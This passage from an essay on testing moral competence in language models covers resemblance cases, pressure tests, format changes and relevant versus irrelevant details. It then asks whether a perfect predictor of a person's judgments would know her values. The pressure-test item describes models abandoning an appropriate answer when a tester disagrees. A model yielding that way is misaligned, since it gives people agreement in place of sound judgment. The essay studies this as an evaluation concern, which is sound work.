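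- **Unfamiliar cases that resemble familiar ones.** One example is an unusual sperm donation that tangles up a family's relationships, so that a father also becomes a half-brother. A model that relies on the resemblance may object for reasons that apply to typical cases of incest, even where they don't apply to this one.
- **Pressure.** After the model has answered, the tester disagrees. The model does badly if it abandons an appropriate answer, or if it finds the appropriate one only once the tester has supplied the evidence.
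- **Changes of format.** The tester asks the same question in different words, or as an open question instead of multiple choice. According to the UAB Reporter, researchers have found models giving opposite answers to identical questions when only the format changed.
- **Relevant and irrelevant details.** The tester varies many features of one scenario. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you do it on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model's answer should change with the party and not with the day.

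The last test seems the most useful for distinguishing a grasp of reasons from matching, because a model has to respond to small changes that matter and ignore those that don't. A model that ignores every small change will fail the party case, and one that reacts to all of them will fail the day case. Passing the pressure and format tests shows only that a model's answers are stable. A model could give the same bad answer in every format and defend it under pressure, even when the tester has a good argument and it should change its answer.

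For all these tests, someone must decide in advance which answers are appropriate and which details matter. It is easy to decide that changing Monday to Tuesday makes no difference, but changing Friday to Saturday can matter a great deal to someone who keeps the Sabbath. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism, and they think it may take a worldwide effort to write tests for different cultures. The same problem arises within a single family, and between Mara's doctor and her oldest friend, who would disagree about the right answer if a tester asked whether her enjoyment is a relevant reason for letting her smoke.

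Researchers also disagree about what moral competence is. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgments, which may be a poor test of the reasoning that real uses require. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. By that definition, someone who can explain well what would be wrong, like Dishaw's hedge fund manager, is not necessarily morally competent.

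May, who co-wrote the roadmap, does not think current systems are morally competent, but he told the UAB Reporter that future ones might be. The roadmap argues that competence would be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well in untested situations. This seems right, because a system that responds to the right reasons should cope with new situations better than one that has memorised the answers to old ones.

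### How a perfect predictor would do

The newest model in these comparisons of moral ratings, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and more recent models may already have closed some of the gaps. A perfect predictor of Mara's judgments may be impossible to build. Schröder and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that no feasible procedure can find, from observations alone, a model that responds like people to every possible input. That would be a reason to distrust any claim that a real system is perfect. But neither the proof nor the models' errors and improvements settle whether a perfect predictor, if one existed, would know what Mara values.

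A perfect predictor would get full marks on every test scored against people's own answers. It would lower its rating when the scenario replaced the briefcase's owner with a key, and it would flip a coin over the kidney exactly when the person would.

A perfect predictor might still fail the tests of competence. If most people objected to the sperm donation for reasons that don't apply to the case, a perfect predictor of their judgments would give the same bad objection, and the tester would mark it wrong. Mara's predictor would call light cigarettes a good compromise. The tester asked what was right and the predictor gave what she would say, so its answer wouldn't show that it predicted poorly or lacked information about her. The tester could ask which of Mara's judgments are mistakes, but the predictor would again give her answer, which would leave out this mistake because she doesn't know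 about the tar.
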